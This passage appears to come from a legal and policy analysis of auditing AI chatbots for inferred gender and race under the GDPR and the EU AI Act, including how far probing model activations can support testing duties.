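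An authority's practical powers are less certain. A company already has its stored logs and test reports, but activations usually no longer exist, so the authority would have to ask the company to run the model again, or run it itself. Article 58 does not mention model weights or probes, and access to equipment also depends on procedural law. A company might argue that a duty to provide information does not require it to conduct research. The authority could reply that a right to audit software means little if the company may refuse to run it.

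The European Commission has separate powers to examine models under the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems and general-purpose models. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can request documents, appoint independent experts and evaluate a model through its programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. That wording seems broad enough to cover probing a model's activations, although it does not mention them.

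The Commission can order such an evaluation to check compliance with the AI Act when the documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks from the most capable models. A pattern of biased career advice across millions of users would fit these powers better than a question they were not written for, such as whether Elena's preferred employer ever learned her gender. Neither set of powers directly helps independent researchers unless an authority or the Commission brings them in.

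### Is it lawful to test for race?

The company can test for different treatment by gender under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but testing by race is harder because Article 9 restricts records of customers' race. The most obvious way to find out whether the chatbot treats Black and White customers differently is to compare the replies they receive, which requires knowing who is Black and who is White. Article 9 would also restrict a saved probe reading of a customer's race.

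Testing with invented customers avoids much of this problem, because a message from a fictional Marcus Washington contains no real person's data. But invented messages tend to contain clear cues, while real ones may reveal race through a combination of dialect, neighbourhood and volunteer work that no tester thought to include. To check for this, the company could recruit volunteers who state their race and explicitly consent to the test. However, volunteers may differ from ordinary customers, and Hai and Li's calculations suggest the company might need thousands of them.

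Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, avoid passing it to others, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and record why they needed it.

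Software that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, so the developer of the hospital recruiter's system could rely on the exception. The 2024 text covers only providers, so a recruiter that just bought the system could not use it. A chatbot that suggests careers is probably not high-risk, so Elena's company probably could not use the exception either. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exception to businesses that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems. The extended exception could cover Elena's company if the company showed that data on invented customers was not enough.

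The exception also fits some tests better than others. Article 10 is about the data that developers use to train, validate and test their systems, so it clearly covers a prepared set of volunteers' applications. Running a race probe on every live conversation is not clearly covered, and would be hard to describe as strictly necessary when auditors could learn the same thing from a sample.

### Is detection good enough to base duties on?

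The case for requiring companies to test is strongest before launch. The company writes the test messages itself, so it can put a known cue in every one and needs only a small sample. Probing also takes little computing for a company that has the weights. Hai and Li needed about ten minutes on a graphics card to process 5,440 sentences with each of their six models, plus several hours on ordinary processors for the probes. Companies that rent a model can at least compare replies. The Russian replies show that decoders can also reveal an inference that nobody had thought to test for.

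The opposing case is strongest when the duty concerns a particular customer. Suppose a company had to tell all its customers what its model had inferred about them, and used a decoder as accurate as the one Choi and colleagues tested on real conversations. The company would misreport what the model appeared to have inferred about gender to about 270 of every 1,000 customers, and would tell some customers about an inference that only the decoder had made. Errors about race or health would also be offensive.

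Better decoders may reduce these errors, but auditors will still need something to check them against. Choi and colleagues compared their decoder's output with the model's later answers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared their descriptions with the text and with other interpretability methods. These checks can make a claim about Elena more credible, but none of them lets an auditor see directly what the model had concluded about her.

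Current methods can therefore support a duty to test a system, but not yet a duty to give each customer a reliable account of what the system inferred about them. A duty to test would also need a minimum standard of sensitivity. Otherwise a company that wanted a clean result could run a weak probe on only 100 conversations. A regulator could require the company to state what share of conversations would have to contain a representation for the audit to probably detect it, and to test more if that share was too high.
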